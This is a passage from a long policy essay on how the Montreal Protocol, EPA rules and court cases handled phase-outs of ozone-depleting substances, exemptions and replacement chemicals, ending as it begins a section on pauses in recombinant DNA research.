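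The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from the records of a few chemical companies and customs offices without inspecting refrigerators. The limits applied to the total for five CFCs, each weighted by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss one kilogram causes relative to that of one kilogram of CFC-11. The treaty gives CFC-11 and CFC-12 an ODP of 1.0 and CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8.

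Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its weighted total was

(1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 tonnes.

At the 50% stage it could use 700 weighted tonnes. It could give up CFC-113 entirely and keep 700 tonnes of CFC-12, or keep all 500 tonnes of CFC-113 and cut CFC-12 to 300 tonnes:

(300 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 700 tonnes.

The government therefore did not have to know in 1987 whether refrigeration engineers or electronics firms would find a replacement first. Industries that could switch cheaply would do so first, and the difficult uses could continue under the remaining allowance. The EPA applied the same idea within the United States by giving producers and importers tradable allowances based on how much they had produced or imported in 1986. The 1989 asbestos ban instead set a separate deadline for each product, so a quick change in floor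 tiles gave the makers of brake linings no extra time.

The treaty froze halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, later than CFCs and counted them separately, so a country could not use cuts in CFCs to justify more halons. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and the treaty gives one halon an ozone-depleting potential of 10.

### Ozone depletion potential as an acceptance test

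The atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles proposed ozone depletion potentials in the early 1980s. Scientists usually calculate them with computer models of the atmosphere, but for a compound containing chlorine a simple approximation shows what matters:

ODP ≈ (L ÷ L₁₁) × (M₁₁ ÷ M) × (n ÷ 3) × f

L is the compound's lifetime in the atmosphere, M its molecular weight and n the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule. L₁₁ and M₁₁ are the same quantities for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms. The factor f measures how readily the compound releases its chlorine in the stratosphere compared with CFC-11.

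HCFC-22 contains hydrogen, so most of it breaks down in the lower atmosphere. It lasts about 12 years, against about 52 for CFC-11, and has one chlorine atom:

(12 ÷ 52) × (137 ÷ 86.5) × (1 ÷ 3) × 0.28 ≈ 0.03.

The treaty later listed HCFC-22's ozone depletion potential at 0.055. This differs from the earlier value by more than half, but either value would make HCFC-22 far less damaging to ozone than the CFCs. HFC-134a has no chlorine or bromine, so its ozone depletion potential is essentially zero. A chemist could work this out in 1987 without a factory to make the compound or a finished refrigerator that used it.

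Ozone depletion potential was a good acceptance test because it applied equally to a compound from DuPont, a rival's compound or water, and did not depend on how the inventor had solved the engineering problem. But the 1987 Montreal Protocol set no maximum potential for substitutes. It restricted only the substances it listed, and HCFC-22 was not listed, so a country could use any amount of it. Congress set a threshold in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which put substances with a potential of 0.2 or more in the strictest class.

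A compound could also prove too damaging to ozone long after it had come into use. Scientists had thought that methyl bromide, an old agricultural fumigant, had little effect on stratospheric ozone. The treaty's 1991 scientific assessment put its ozone depletion potential at 0.6, with a range of 0.44 to 0.69, and even the low end was well above the American threshold. Article 2(9) of the treaty let the parties revise the official values as the science improved.

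The test covered only damage to ozone. Toxicity and flammability needed their own tests, and some compounds with an ozone depletion potential of zero, including HFC-134a, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

### Trade, expert panels and faster cuts

The treaty required members to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of its entry into force, so that a country could not stay outside it and sell cheap CFCs to members. Bans on products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow. From 1993, any CFCs a member exported to a non-member counted towards the exporter's consumption. These rules protected companies that invested in replacements from being undercut, and gave importing countries a reason to join. By January 1993 the treaty had 83 members, which accounted for over 90% of world consumption, and every country has since ratified it.

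The treaty also requires its members to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, with the help of expert panels. Separate panels assess the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technology and its cost. Many members of the technology panel have come from companies that use the chemicals. An engineer who had removed CFC-113 from one production line could therefore tell governments and competitors that it was possible.

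After a review, the parties can tighten the schedule for substances already on the list. This change, called an adjustment, binds every party without new ratification, and a two-thirds majority can adopt it if consensus fails. Adding new substances requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Within five years, the parties had used these powers to turn a 50% cut into a phase-out.

| Decision | Interim limits on CFCs (share of 1986 level) | Final limit |
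|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993 | 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | Zero from 1996, except essential uses |

Worse news about the ozone layer prompted both changes. The scientific assessment before the London meeting reported winter losses of 3 to 5% over the northern hemisphere that natural causes could not explain. The next assessment found losses in spring and summer too, when people spend more time outdoors. But the parties also knew more about replacements at each meeting than at the previous one, and could choose dates accordingly.

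### What DuPont knew

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which brought in roughly 2% of its revenue. It began looking for replacements in the mid-1970s and identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement for CFC-12, but it wound down the search around 1980.

The company had found no chemical reason to abandon the candidate replacements, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay that unless regulation forced them to. Such regulation came to look less likely because Ronald Reagan's administration was hostile to new rules and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984.

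In 1986 DuPont said it could have replacements on the market in about five years if there were demand for them. That September it supported an international limit on CFCs but still opposed a phase-out. On 4 March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop production. He wrote that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was already declining well outside Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

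The replacements then came at about the pace DuPont had forecast. Competing producers pooled their toxicity tests so that each compound needed testing only once. DuPont and ICI, its British rival, opened plants for HFC-134a around 1990 and 1991. Oil companies developed synthetic lubricants that mixed with it, and by the mid-1990s nearly all new American cars with air conditioning used HFC-134a.

Some users of CFCs found that they did not need a new fluorocarbon. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a circuit-board cleaner made from compounds found in citrus peel. Other electronics firms cleaned with water, or changed the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The EPA reported that by January 1993 American production of CFCs and the other most damaging substances was more than 40% below the treaty's limits. Congress had helped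 by introducing a tax on CFCs in 1990 that rose every year.

### Did the treaty force the technology?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet at acceptable cost, and that the certainty of a shrinking market then drew investment in replacements. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's tenth scientific review, likewise concludes that the controls "stimulated the development of replacement substances".

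Others think the treaty only required what industry was already close to being able to do. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported international limits partly because it expected to profit from the replacements. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make, whereas the new compounds were harder to make and sold for more. The first targets were also fairly mild. Europe and Japan still used large quantities of CFCs in sprays, and could meet much of a 50% cut by reducing that use, as American companies had in the 1970s.

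The range of possible refrigerants was small. In 1987 Mark McLinden and David Didion, engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards, searched systematically for compounds that boil at suitable temperatures. In the family they favoured, adding hydrogen tends to make a molecule flammable, adding chlorine tends to make it toxic and harmful to ozone, and removing all the hydrogen tends to make it last too long in the atmosphere. This left a short list that included HFC-134a.

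The timing supports Benedick on one important point. DuPont had known about HFC-134a for about a decade before the treaty but had not built a plant to make it. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugénie Dugoua compared research on CFC replacements with research on other hazardous chemicals and found that patents and scientific articles on the replacements rose sharply after 1987. This increase suggests that companies had not already finished the work.

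The two accounts mostly concern different parts of the schedule. The 1987 cuts required little that was new for sprays and packaging, while the phase-out agreed in 1990 and 1992 also required replacements for the difficult uses. Even for those uses, companies mainly had to build plants, test toxicity and redesign equipment, and did not have to discover a new kind of molecule. A government that set a similar deadline with no candidate replacement would take a much larger risk, and the success of the Montreal Protocol provides little evidence about the outcome.

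### The car deadline that kept moving

Congress had taken a larger risk with cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by the 1975 model year, and in nitrogen oxides a year later. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Manufacturers were experimenting with catalytic converters, which worked when new but wore out, and each durability test took months.

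The act let a manufacturer ask for one extra year. The EPA could grant it only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had made every good-faith effort and shown that the technology was not available, and the National Academy of Sciences had not found that it was. In 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the companies' requests, although the Academy had reported that the necessary technology was not yet available. Hardly any of the companies' test cars had met the limits, but the agency took the results from the better ones, adjusted them for expected improvements in catalysts and fuel, and predicted that the 1975 models would pass.

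In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges accepted that Congress meant to make manufacturers develop new technology, and that the law allowed some models to be discontinued as long as manufacturers could broadly meet demand for new cars. The companies had the burden of showing that the technology was unavailable. But once they had produced substantial evidence, including the Academy's report, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable, and the court found that it had not.

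The court also compared the harm that each possible mistake would do. If the EPA wrongly granted the extra year, one year's new cars would pollute somewhat more than necessary. If it wrongly refused, a major manufacturer might have nothing it could legally sell, which would seriously hurt jobs and the economy. The court thought the second mistake was much worse. This reasoning is sensible for a single year, but it applies again the next year if the technology is still missing, and manufacturers can foresee that.

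Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973, with interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalysts. Congress postponed the full limits in 1974. The EPA granted another delay in 1975 because the new catalysts might emit sulphuric acid, and Congress postponed the limits again in 1977. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure did not return until the 1990s.

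Car emissions still fell a great deal despite the missed deadlines. The design of the rules partly explains why the deadlines for cars moved later while those for CFCs moved earlier. Every new car had to meet the full limit at once, whereas the CFC limits tightened in steps and left an allowance for whoever was last to switch. Unlike a CFC producer, a carmaker could apply for relief on its own behalf, so it had some reason to avoid proving that the technology worked. The 1987 treaty allowed governments to cancel the final cut to 50%, but only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption.

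The companies also had different interests. DuPont could charge more for the replacement than for CFC-12, whereas fitting a catalyst made a carmaker's cars more expensive but no better to drive.

### The ozone layer since 1987

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFC-12 can last for more than a century. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

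NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due in full at the end of the year. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. It found clear recovery in the upper stratosphere. In the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, models predict a small improvement that measurements do not yet show.

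Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, measured by ozone lost. The 2026 hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres at its peak, the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong polar winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

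Atmospheric measurements have also revealed breaches of the ban. Scientists found more CFC-11 in the air than reported production could explain and traced at least half of the excess to one region. Emissions then fell substantially.

A larger problem now is production that the treaty permits. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances used up in making other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

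## Exempting some uses and approving replacements

Some users of CFCs in rich countries were almost certain to have no replacement by the 1996 deadline, so the Copenhagen meeting that set the deadline also adopted a test for essential uses. Such an exemption gives users more time, but it can also let a hazard continue indefinitely. The outcome depends largely on who has to act to keep the exemption in force. For all other uses, regulators had to decide which replacements to allow, and several that they accepted later caused problems of their own.

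### The essential-use test

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets two conditions for exempting a use. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a government may allow new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks and recycled material are insufficient.

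A company must apply through its government, which nominates the use at least nine months (six for halons) before the meeting where governments decide on it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's technical panel, then works out how much of the substance the use needs, for how long, and what would bring alternatives to market sooner. It reports at least three months before the meeting. Its later reports must also consider which existing exemptions no longer qualify.

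In practice, governments exempted a specific tonnage for a specific year. The waiver in the EPA's 1989 asbestos rule also required the user to make the case for more time. But a nomination under the treaty goes to experts who see every country's claims and will probably know if a manufacturer in one country has already done what a manufacturer in another says is impossible.

The condition on stocks has postponed one difficult case. Airliners carry halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Rich countries stopped making it in 1994, and airlines have since relied on halon recovered from old equipment, some of it from scrapped ships. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) estimates that the supply will run out in 2035, give or take four years. The panel knows of no new extinguishing agent in development. If airlines then need newly made halon, governments will have to nominate annual quantities,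 but the panel warns that no government will be able to work out how much its own civil aviation needs.

### Asthma inhalers from 1996 to 2016

A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant to spray a fixed dose of medicine into the lungs, and for decades that propellant was a CFC. When the ban took effect in 1996, CFC-free inhalers were not available for the hundreds of millions of people who relied on the old ones, according to APCTT, a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific. A new propellant changes how the drug dissolves and how large the droplets are, so manufacturers had to redesign valves, run clinical trials and win approval for each medicine separately.

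The amounts rose at first. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols* (2015), an article from an industry website, puts the peak at around 10,000 tonnes in 1997, a year after the ban, and the 2013 amount at about 300 tonnes. In the United States, the EPA allowed inhaler makers 1,002.4 tonnes for 2006, in a rule that took effect only that October, and 167 tonnes for 2007.

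From 2000, governments withdrew the exemption one medicine at a time. When a country had enough suitable CFC-free inhalers for a drug, it declared that CFCs were no longer essential for that drug. Austria and Belgium, for example, eventually did this for all eleven quick-acting bronchodilators on a European list. This let the exemption shrink as replacements arrived, so a delay in replacing one medicine did not delay the others.

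American pharmacies stopped selling CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. The new inhalers were still under patent, so patients who had bought cheap generics had to pay more. The test requires an alternative to be economically feasible but does not specify who must be able to afford it.

By 2013, the parties to the Montreal Protocol were opening their decision for the following year with a reminder that inhalers do not qualify for essential-use exemptions once feasible and acceptable alternatives are available. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat recorded that two countries still held such exemptions in 2015, for CFCs or for the solvent carbon tetrachloride. In 2016, it announced the final phase-out of CFCs, including those in inhalers.

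The temporary exemption took twenty years to end, partly because developing countries did not come under the test until their own CFC ban took effect in 2010. It ended without leaving large numbers of patients untreated. Governments had to renew their permission regularly, and each renewal became harder to justify as more companies sold CFC-free inhalers.

### Two exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests and diseases in soil before planting crops such as strawberries. The treaty required rich countries to end this use from January 2005 and developing countries from January 2015. It also allowed exemptions for critical uses, with a test that was easier to meet than the one for CFCs. Under a 1997 decision, a use is critical if losing methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption and no feasible alternative exists. Commercial losses could therefore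 justify a use that was not necessary for health or safety.

Governments made over 140 requests for critical uses of methyl bromide in 2005, totalling about 18,700 tonnes, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). They approved 16,050 tonnes, of which the United States received 9,553, or 60%. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that rich countries obtained these exemptions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed.

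New production for a critical use is allowed only if stocks are insufficient, but in 2004 American companies held about 13,000 tonnes, more than the entire American exemption for 2005. TEAP points out that stocks belong to private owners and may not be readily available to the growers who need them. Most stocks of most chemicals are privately owned, though, so on this reasoning the condition does little to limit new production.

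The approved amounts for rich countries nevertheless fell to 3,867 tonnes in 2010, 412 in 2015 and 35 in 2017. TEAP warns that this decline does not directly measure how fast farmers adopted alternatives, because some may have been using up old stocks.

The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, in Canada. It allowed 5.261 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020. Other countries had found workable fumigants for the same crop, but the provincial government would not allow them because of the risk to groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. A rule meant to protect drinking water helped prolong the use of an ozone-depleting gas. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. TEAP received no applications in 2026.

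The treaty separately exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, meaning the fumigation of traded goods such as grain and timber to stop pests from spreading or to meet official export rules. Governments don't have to nominate these uses, and the treaty sets no limit on their quantity and no end date for the exemption. Reported production for these uses was 8,935 tonnes in 2024, more than half of what governments approved for critical uses in 2005. According to TEAP, atmospheric methyl bromide has stopped declining while these uses continue, and their emissions are about as large as those eliminated by phasing out critical uses.

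The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because an importing country may insist on methyl bromide, leaving the exporter little choice, and TEAP expects some quarantine uses to remain necessary for a long time. Pre-shipment treatment is the clearer example, because the exemption continues even though several alternatives, including heat, cold and other fumigants, work at least as well there and are safer for people and the environment. Exporters keep access to methyl bromide unless governments agree to change the treaty, whereas strawberry growers lost it unless a government applied again and persuaded the others.

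A permanent exemption also makes a ban harder to police, because factories still make the substance and dealers still ship it. TEAP reports that surveys have found methyl bromide in sectors with no permission to use it. It also cites research on emissions in China of roughly 4,000–9,000 tonnes a year. Nobody has established their source, so they can't yet be attributed to the exemption.

### Time limits in American chemical law

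Section 6(g) of the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos in 2024, allows the agency to exempt some uses. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2023), the EPA may exempt a critical or essential use that has no technically and economically feasible safer alternative, taking hazard and exposure into account. It may also exempt a use if compliance would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure, or if the use substantially benefits health, the environment or public safety compared with the available alternatives.

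The EPA must set a time limit on each exemption and attach conditions that protect people while it lasts. It can extend the limit only by issuing another rule. These requirements are stricter than those of the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide. They are looser than the treaty's essential-use test, because the agency that wrote the ban also decides on the exemption and no outside panel compares the applicant with its foreign competitors. The economic ground for an exemption is particularly broad, because the applicant does not have to show that alternatives are missing.

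The EPA banned trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that causes cancer, but included time-limited exemptions in the rule, which the Ohio Chemistry Technology Council (2025) challenged in court. One exemption covers the use of TCE to make battery separators, the thin sheets that keep the plates apart in lead-acid batteries. The EPA had also left battery separators out of its 1989 asbestos ban.

The companies involved then asked for easier terms. In July 2025 the Alliance for a Strong U.S. Battery Sector and Microporous (2025) petitioned the EPA to reconsider the interim limit on workers' exposure and parts of the workplace protection programme that came with the exemption. They stressed that ambulances, fire trucks and military vehicles depend on these batteries. An essential user has a strong bargaining position, because a regulator who has officially found that the country cannot do without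 a product can hardly threaten to close the factory that makes it.

A much narrower exemption in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lets NASA use TCE in an emergency that requires action within 15 days to protect safety, a mission or the environment. NASA may do so only if no safer alternative is feasible during the emergency, and it must document its reasons if the use lasts longer than 15 days.

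### How the EPA judges a replacement

In 1990, Congress made it unlawful to replace an ozone-depleting substance with anything that the EPA finds may be harmful, if the agency has identified a less risky alternative that is "currently or potentially available". The EPA implemented this in 1994 through its Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP) programme.

A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before selling a new substitute. It submits the compound's physical and chemical properties, its ozone depletion and global warming potentials, and data on toxicity and flammability. The EPA also asks how customers will use the product and what the process involves. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Agency review of SNAP submissions*, the 90 days start only when the EPA has adequate data. If the agency does not decide within that period, the company may start selling.

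The reviewers consider a substitute's flammability, cost and availability, and its effects on the atmosphere, ecosystems, workers, consumers and the general population. They can accept it without restrictions, accept it with conditions such as special fittings, limit it to specialised uses where nothing else works, or reject it. Submissions still under review are listed as pending.

The EPA compares a substitute with the other options for the same use and does not require it to be free of risk, so it can accept a compound in one product and reject it in another. EPA (1994) accepted HFC-134a for car air conditioners, which are supposed to keep their refrigerant sealed in, but EPA (1999) rejected it for self-chilling drinks cans, which would have released the gas into the air when opened.

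The EPA also decided not to rank all substitutes by a single score, because the evidence varied too much in quality and the agency wanted room for judgment. It planned to restrict only substitutes that were significantly worse than the others. These choices are sensible when the risks are as different as fire and cancer. But chemists could not calculate in advance whether a compound would pass a SNAP review, the way they could with the ozone threshold that Congress set in 1990.

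A review that covers many hazards can also keep a good replacement off the market. German companies began selling refrigerators cooled by isobutane in 1993. Isobutane does not damage the ozone layer and causes very little warming, but it is flammable. The EPA did not accept it for household refrigerators until 2011, and then only up to 57 grams per appliance. By then, manufacturers elsewhere had sold hundreds of millions of isobutane refrigerators.

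### From CFCs to HFOs

Most fluorinated replacements came in three generations. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), such as HCFC-22, break down sooner than CFCs but still carry some chlorine to the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are HFCs with a double bond between two carbon atoms. This bond reacts so readily that most HFOs last only days or weeks in the air.

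Global warming potential (GWP) measures how much warming a kilogram of a gas causes over a century, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The table gives the treaty's values for the first three compounds. For HFO-1234ze(E), it gives the range the EPA used when reviewing a refrigerant blend that contains the compound.

| Compound | Typical use | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential |
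|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators and car air conditioners until the mid-1990s | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Home air conditioners | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | Refrigerators, car air conditioners, inhalers | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | New car air conditioners | 0 | 4 or less |
| HFO-1234ze(E) | Foams, refrigerant blends | 0 | 1–6 |

Judged by ozone depletion alone, HFC-134a was a perfect replacement, and the treaty set no limit on warming until 2016. But the warming hazard was known long before then. In 1993 President Clinton told the EPA to narrow the uses of HFCs with a high warming potential. When several companies argued in 1994 that the EPA had no authority to consider warming, the agency replied that overall risk included it. The EPA explained, however, that it mostly compared warming gases with each other and did not try to weigh warming against ozone loss. It could measure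 warming potential but had not set a maximum acceptable level, so it accepted HFC-134a wherever nothing clearly better was available.

HFC-134a, often given as an example of regrettable substitution, does warm the planet, but only about 13% as much per kilogram as CFC-12. Rejecting it in 1994 would probably have prolonged the use of CFCs or HCFCs, which were worse for both the ozone layer and the climate. Its contribution to warming grew because sales of air conditioners and refrigerators rose for decades, and because it became the standard after regulators accepted it as an improvement.

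CFCs themselves are a better example of a hazard that no one had thought to test for. Around 1930, they passed the tests that mattered to refrigeration engineers, which were for flammability and toxicity. More testing of the same kind would have made people more confident in CFCs without revealing the danger.

HCFCs also depleted ozone, but less severely, and governments accepted them as a temporary step. The EPA sometimes refused to allow even temporary use. For example, it rejected HCFC-141b as a replacement for the solvent methyl chloroform because the two have about the same ozone depletion potential (0.11 for HCFC-141b), so the switch would have achieved very little. The agency gave extra time to companies that had already switched to HCFC-141b when it seemed a real improvement.

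Temporary replacements such as HCFCs have lasted a long time. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the latest annual HCFC consumption of 147 developing countries was 218,555 tonnes, equivalent to 12,857 tonnes of CFC-11 when weighted by ozone depletion potential. These countries are ahead of the treaty's schedule, but the group is concerned that HCFC production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014. China, a major producer, set no production quota for HCFC-141b in 2026, and TEAP expects the supply to end.

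### Ordering a second replacement

In 2015 the EPA moved some HFCs, including HFC-134a, to the list of prohibited substitutes for certain uses in aerosols, car air conditioners, shop refrigerators and foams. According to Columbia Law School's *D.C. Circuit Decision on HFC Rule* (2017), the same rule approved several alternatives that cause less warming. Two manufacturers of HFC-134a, Mexichem and Arkema, sued. Chemours and Honeywell, which were selling HFOs, joined the case on the EPA's side. Chemours had been DuPont's fluorochemicals business, and DuPont had similarly come to support limits on CFCs when it had replacements to sell.

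*Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017) depended on the meaning of "replace". The law forbids companies to replace an ozone-depleting substance with a prohibited substitute, but most of the companies affected had given up ozone-depleting substances years earlier. The EPA argued that a company replaces the old substance every time it uses the new one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a two-to-one majority, held that replacement happens only once. He objected that the EPA's reading would still give it authority over a substitute a hundred years later. Judge Robert Wilkins dissented, pointing out that the dictionaries the majority cited also define "replace" as to "substitute for". He thought the law was ambiguous enough for the court to accept the agency's reading.

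Kavanaugh called the EPA's interpretation novel and quoted a 1994 statement in which the agency said it had no power to review substitutes for substances that do not deplete ozone. But the agency's 1994 rule also contains the interpretation he rejected. The EPA wrote then that companies "replace" an ozone-depleting substance each time they use a substitute, since otherwise they could escape a prohibition by switching before the agency finished its review. Each side could therefore cite a 1994 EPA position, and the two positions were hard to reconcile. *Setback for EPA in Regulating Gases with High Global Warming* (2017), on the legal blog Legal Planet, criticised the majority for concentrating on the word "replace" in a law meant to reduce overall risk.

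The court unanimously upheld the decision to put HFCs on the prohibited list. The EPA could still stop companies that used ozone-depleting substances from switching to HFCs, but this power was of little use because few such companies were left, if any. The judges noted that the EPA could use other laws against HFCs, including the Toxic Substances Control Act, and allowed it to reconsider whether it could withdraw an old approval retroactively. In 2019 the same court applied its ruling to a second HFC rule, according to Climate Case Chart's *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA*.

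In 1994, companies asked for a guaranteed period in which they could use an accepted substitute, and some suggested ten years. They argued that they would switch faster if they knew they could recover their investment. The EPA refused, although it could allow extra time case by case. The 2017 ruling gave companies that had already switched to HFCs more protection than they had requested, because under this law the EPA could not set an end date for their use of HFCs. A fixed period would have been a reasonable compromise because it would have encouraged companies to give up CFCs without letting them keep the first acceptable replacement forever.

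Governments had meanwhile added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which weighted them by global warming potential. Most rich countries must cut their weighted consumption by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. The remaining allowance lets governments keep some difficult uses going without arguing over each one. In 2020, Congress passed a law giving the EPA authority to phase down HFCs, and the United States ratified the amendment in 2022. EPA's *SNAP Program Overview* now warns that substitutes the agency has accepted since 1994 may be restricted under the 2020 law.

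Some industries are now replacing the substitutes they adopted earlier. The EPA accepted HFO-1234yf for new cars in March 2011. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Subpart G of Part 82* (2025), which reproduces the federal regulations, lists HFC-134a as acceptable in new passenger cars only up to model year 2020. Inhaler makers, who mostly changed from CFCs to HFC-134a, have to run trials and seek approvals again. TEAP reports that the first inhaler with a lower-warming propellant has gone on sale in Britain and that at least ten companies are developing others. It also warns that smaller manufacturers in poorer countries may not be able to afford a second change.

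### What HFOs leave behind

HFOs warm the planet very little because they break down quickly, so their safety depends partly on what they break down into. In the air, HFO-1234yf converts almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which falls in rain. Each molecule yields one molecule of TFA with almost exactly the same weight, so a kilogram of refrigerant that leaks from a car becomes about a kilogram of acid. Only about 7–20% of HFC-134a molecules become TFA, and they take much longer to do so. HFO-1234ze(E) produces much less TFA than HFO-1234yf.

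TFA dissolves easily in water and builds up in some plants, and no known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate. The treaty's scientific panels concluded in 2022 that the amounts they expected posed little risk to people or ecosystems, but recommended further monitoring. In 2025, German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, partly because the offspring of exposed rabbits had malformations. The rabbits received far higher doses than people get from drinking water. Some pesticides and medicines also break down into TFA, so finding it in groundwater is not enough to determine how much came from refrigerants.

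On this evidence, TFA from HFOs is not doing serious harm at present. The stronger reason for concern is that its concentration will keep rising as long as factories make compounds that turn into it, and nobody knows how to remove it from the world's water if a lower safety limit proves necessary. The EPA considered TFA when it approved HFO-1234yf, so this was not an oversight like the one with CFCs. But a test based on today's concentration is little help in judging a substance that accumulates. The treaty's members have asked their panels to cover breakdown products in the 2026 assessments.

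Regulators can guard against unknown hazards by restricting substances because they persist, without waiting for proof of a particular harm. The European Union is considering this for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that are very persistent or break down into others that are. TEAP says the restriction could cover HFOs and their breakdown products. Such a rule might have restricted CFCs if it had existed in 1930, but it can also remove replacements that people need for other reasons. Some manufacturers and users say they are already delaying investments because they don't know which compounds will remain legal.

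The restriction might ban 2-BTP, one of the few replacements for halon in aircraft fire extinguishers. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency published a draft opinion that recommended a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers. It proposed no exemption for a mixture of 2-BTP and carbon dioxide that might replace halon 1301 in cargo holds. If the ban covers that mixture, airlines may need halon for longer than the recycled supply lasts, and governments would have to consider whether to allow halon production to resume.

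## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research halted until rules were written

The bans on CFCs left chemists free to look for better alternatives, whereas a halt on research can stop that search. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them within a few years, under rules that scientists had largely written. A later halt on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous ended in 2017 and began again in 2025. Since July 2026, American policy has barred federal funding for such work altogether.

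### A cancer virus and a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, researchers typically splice a gene from another organism into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. It grew easily, and Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* notes that biologists arguably understood it better than any other species, including humans.

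In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes cancer in hamster cells, and Pollack worried that the bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg postponed the experiment.

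By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made splicing DNA much easier, and other laboratories were asking for their plasmids. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these laboratories wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled that he was "really shocked."

### What the 1974 letter asked scientists to defer

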